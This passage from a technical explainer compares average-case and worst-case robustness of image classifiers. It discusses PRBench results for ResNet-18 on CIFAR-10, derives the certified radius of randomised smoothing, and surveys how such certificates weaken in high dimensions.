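Natural disturbances aren't uniform in a ball either. In the earlier cube example, the classifier is wrong when the average pixel change exceeds 0.058r. Independent noise in each pixel mostly cancels out, which is why p is so small. But if a change in lighting shifts every pixel by the same amount, drawn uniformly between −r and r, the classifier is wrong 47% of the time. Both disturbances stay inside the same cube, but the failure probability is more than 30 million times as high with the lighting change.

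Webb and colleagues can answer this by letting the user choose another distribution, such as one that includes lighting changes. That works only if the user has thought of the disturbance and can model it. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution will often be unknown, and suggest that a standard distribution can still be informative. It can help to compare two networks, for example, but the estimated failure rate may be far from the one that a safety standard limits.

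Even with the right distribution, the number of failures over time depends on how often the disturbance occurs. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures per second, each with fresh noise and a failure probability of 0.000000014. The system would mislabel about one picture per month of continuous use.

Worst-case robustness also depends on the choice of norm and radius, but it doesn't have to be a yes-or-no measure. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues compute, for each image, the largest radius within which a verifier can prove that no failure exists. Measuring these radii answers the complaint that worst-case measures can't grade networks that fail somewhere. For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, but complete verification took too much computation to give reliable distributions for CIFAR-10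 and traffic-sign images. The radii also don't show how common failures are beyond them.

For a vibrating sensor, the average case is what matters, provided the distribution is realistic. For a spam filter or a face-recognition lock, someone gains from finding the rare failure, so a small p is no evidence of safety. A self-driving car faces both weather and people who might tamper with road signs, so it needs evidence about both the average case and the worst case.

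### Both measures on the same networks

Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness for the 229 models in PRBench. The table gives their results for the ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform in a cube with the given radius, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise columns show how often the network's label stays correct, averaged over images that it classifies correctly without noise. The last column shows the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under Auto-Attack, a strong set of attacks.

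| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.12 | Auto-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| On images with uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| On images attacked with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| AT-PR, which combines both aims | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% |

The two measures differed widely for the ordinary network. At a noise radius of 0.03, p was at most 1% for 89.8% of the images the network classified correctly, yet Auto-Attack succeeded on all of them.

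Adversarial training improved resistance to both attacks and random noise, while training on random noise improved only resistance to noise. Zhang and colleagues say that resistance to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that separate training methods for it may have limited practical use.

However, the noise columns leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise, and adversarial training produces more of those. Multiplying by the accuracy gives the approximate share of all noisy images that each network gets right. At a radius of 0.03, that share is 92.6% for ordinary training, 93.3% for training on noise and 83.5% for training against PGD. At 0.12, the figures are 44.6%, 66.4% and 79.5%. Adversarial training therefore helps overall only when the noise is fairly strong.

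The two measures also rank similar networks differently. PRBench includes six kinds of adversarial training. For each, dividing the Auto-Attack result by the accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. This share ranges from 51% to 65%, and ranking the six networks by it reverses their order at a noise radius of 0.03, apart from one tie. The noise results differ by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the reversal may not hold for other networks, but a small difference in p is a poor guide to which network resists attacks better.

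These networks' accuracy also depends on the type of noise. At a noise setting of 0.12, the ordinary network keeps the right label for 47.07% of uniform disturbances, 30.6% of Gaussian ones and 29.79% of Laplace ones, which have heavier tails.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can give a worst-case guarantee for a modified classifier. Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier f with a new one, g, which returns the label f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the best guarantee for g that can be derived from the label probabilities alone.

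Suppose f returns label A for at least a share p of noisy copies of x, where p is above ½. In this derivation, p is that lower bound, not the failure fraction. The attacker adds a vector δ to x, which shifts every noisy copy by δ. We want to know how far the attacker can shift the copies before A might lose its majority.

1. Compare the density of the moved cloud with that of the original cloud at the point x + z. The ratio is exp(δ·z/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)), so it depends only on how far z points in the direction of δ.
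2. The worst possible f returns A where this ratio is lowest, because those points lose the most probability when the cloud moves. The region with label A is then everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. In the original cloud, the component of the noise along δ is normal with standard deviation σ. For A to have probability p, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
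4. Moving the cloud shifts this component by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

So g returns A everywhere within the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. The proof makes no assumption about f, so f can be a network of any size. If f is linear, g is the same classifier as f, and R is the exact distance to the boundary when p is exact. For other networks, the guarantee doesn't apply to f, which can have failures much closer to x.

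In practice, p is estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the most likely label and 100,000 new draws to compute a lower confidence limit on its probability. If all N new draws get that label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N), so the certified radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/N)).

| Certified radius | Draws needed if all return the same label |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
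| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

With 100,000 draws, the largest possible radius is 3.81σ, even if f returns the same label for every input. The number of draws needed for a radius R doesn't depend on the dimension, but it grows roughly like e^(R²/(2σ²)).

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy ones. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, they certified the correct label for 49% of test images at radius 0.5, and accuracy without an attack was 67%. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at radius 3, and accuracy without an attack was 44%. A change of length 1 can alter one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each.

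Certifying one image with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds. Predicting with g needs fewer draws, and a prediction with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds. The program abstains when the vote is too close, so an attacker may be able to force abstentions just inside the certified radius, although the label g would return with unlimited draws stays the same.

### Limits in high dimension

The draws used to measure the failure fraction can also support a worst-case guarantee for a classifier that takes a vote over the input ball. An attacker who moves the centre moves the ball with it. If f was right everywhere in the old ball, the vote stays right as long as more than half of the new ball lies inside the old one. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) computes this overlap as two spherical caps. In 3,072 dimensions, the overlap falls to half when the centre has moved by only 0.024r.

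The same guarantee is much weaker for a cube. If the attacker changes every pixel by s, the overlap is (1 − s/(2r))ⁿ. In 3,072 dimensions, this falls to half at s = 0.00045r. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) use this argument to prove that uniform noise in a cube cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius of 2r/n or more. They prove the same limit for uniform noise in an ℓ1 ball, whatever norm constrains the attacker.

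Gaussian noise does better, but its ℓ∞ guarantee also weakens as the dimension grows. Changing each pixel by up to s can produce a change of length s√n, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)/√n. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws that all agree, the radius is 8.8/255 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 1.3/255 for a 224 × 224 one.

Kumar and colleagues show that switching to another noise distribution doesn't avoid this 1/√n decline if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels and its standard deviation stays fixed. Their proof considers a classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixels. Random noise changes the sum by about σ√n, but an attacker who changes every pixel by s changes it by sn. For an ℓq norm with q above 2, the certified radius declines like 1/n^(1/2 − 1/q).

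For ℓ2, the certified radius doesn't shrink with the dimension if σ stays the same. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit of 5/√n times a radius that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is about σ√n, so the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. The certified radius does shrink relative to the length of the noise. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that with a million dimensions, noise of length 1,000σ certifies a radius of about 4σ at best.

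Higher resolution can offset some of these limits because it lets f tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues give the example of enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels. Averaging each 4 × 4 block recovers the smaller image and divides the noise by four, so σ can be four times as large. Since √n is also four times as large, the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution doesn't help if the extra pixels carry details the classifier needs.

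Better certificates might also help. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues that the limits come from current certification methods, not from smoothing itself. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is the best possible if p is all one knows about f, but one can certify a larger radius by also using information about how the probability changes near x. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) instead puts less noise on the most important pixels. Its experiments include only two earlier methods each for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because few studies cover those norms.
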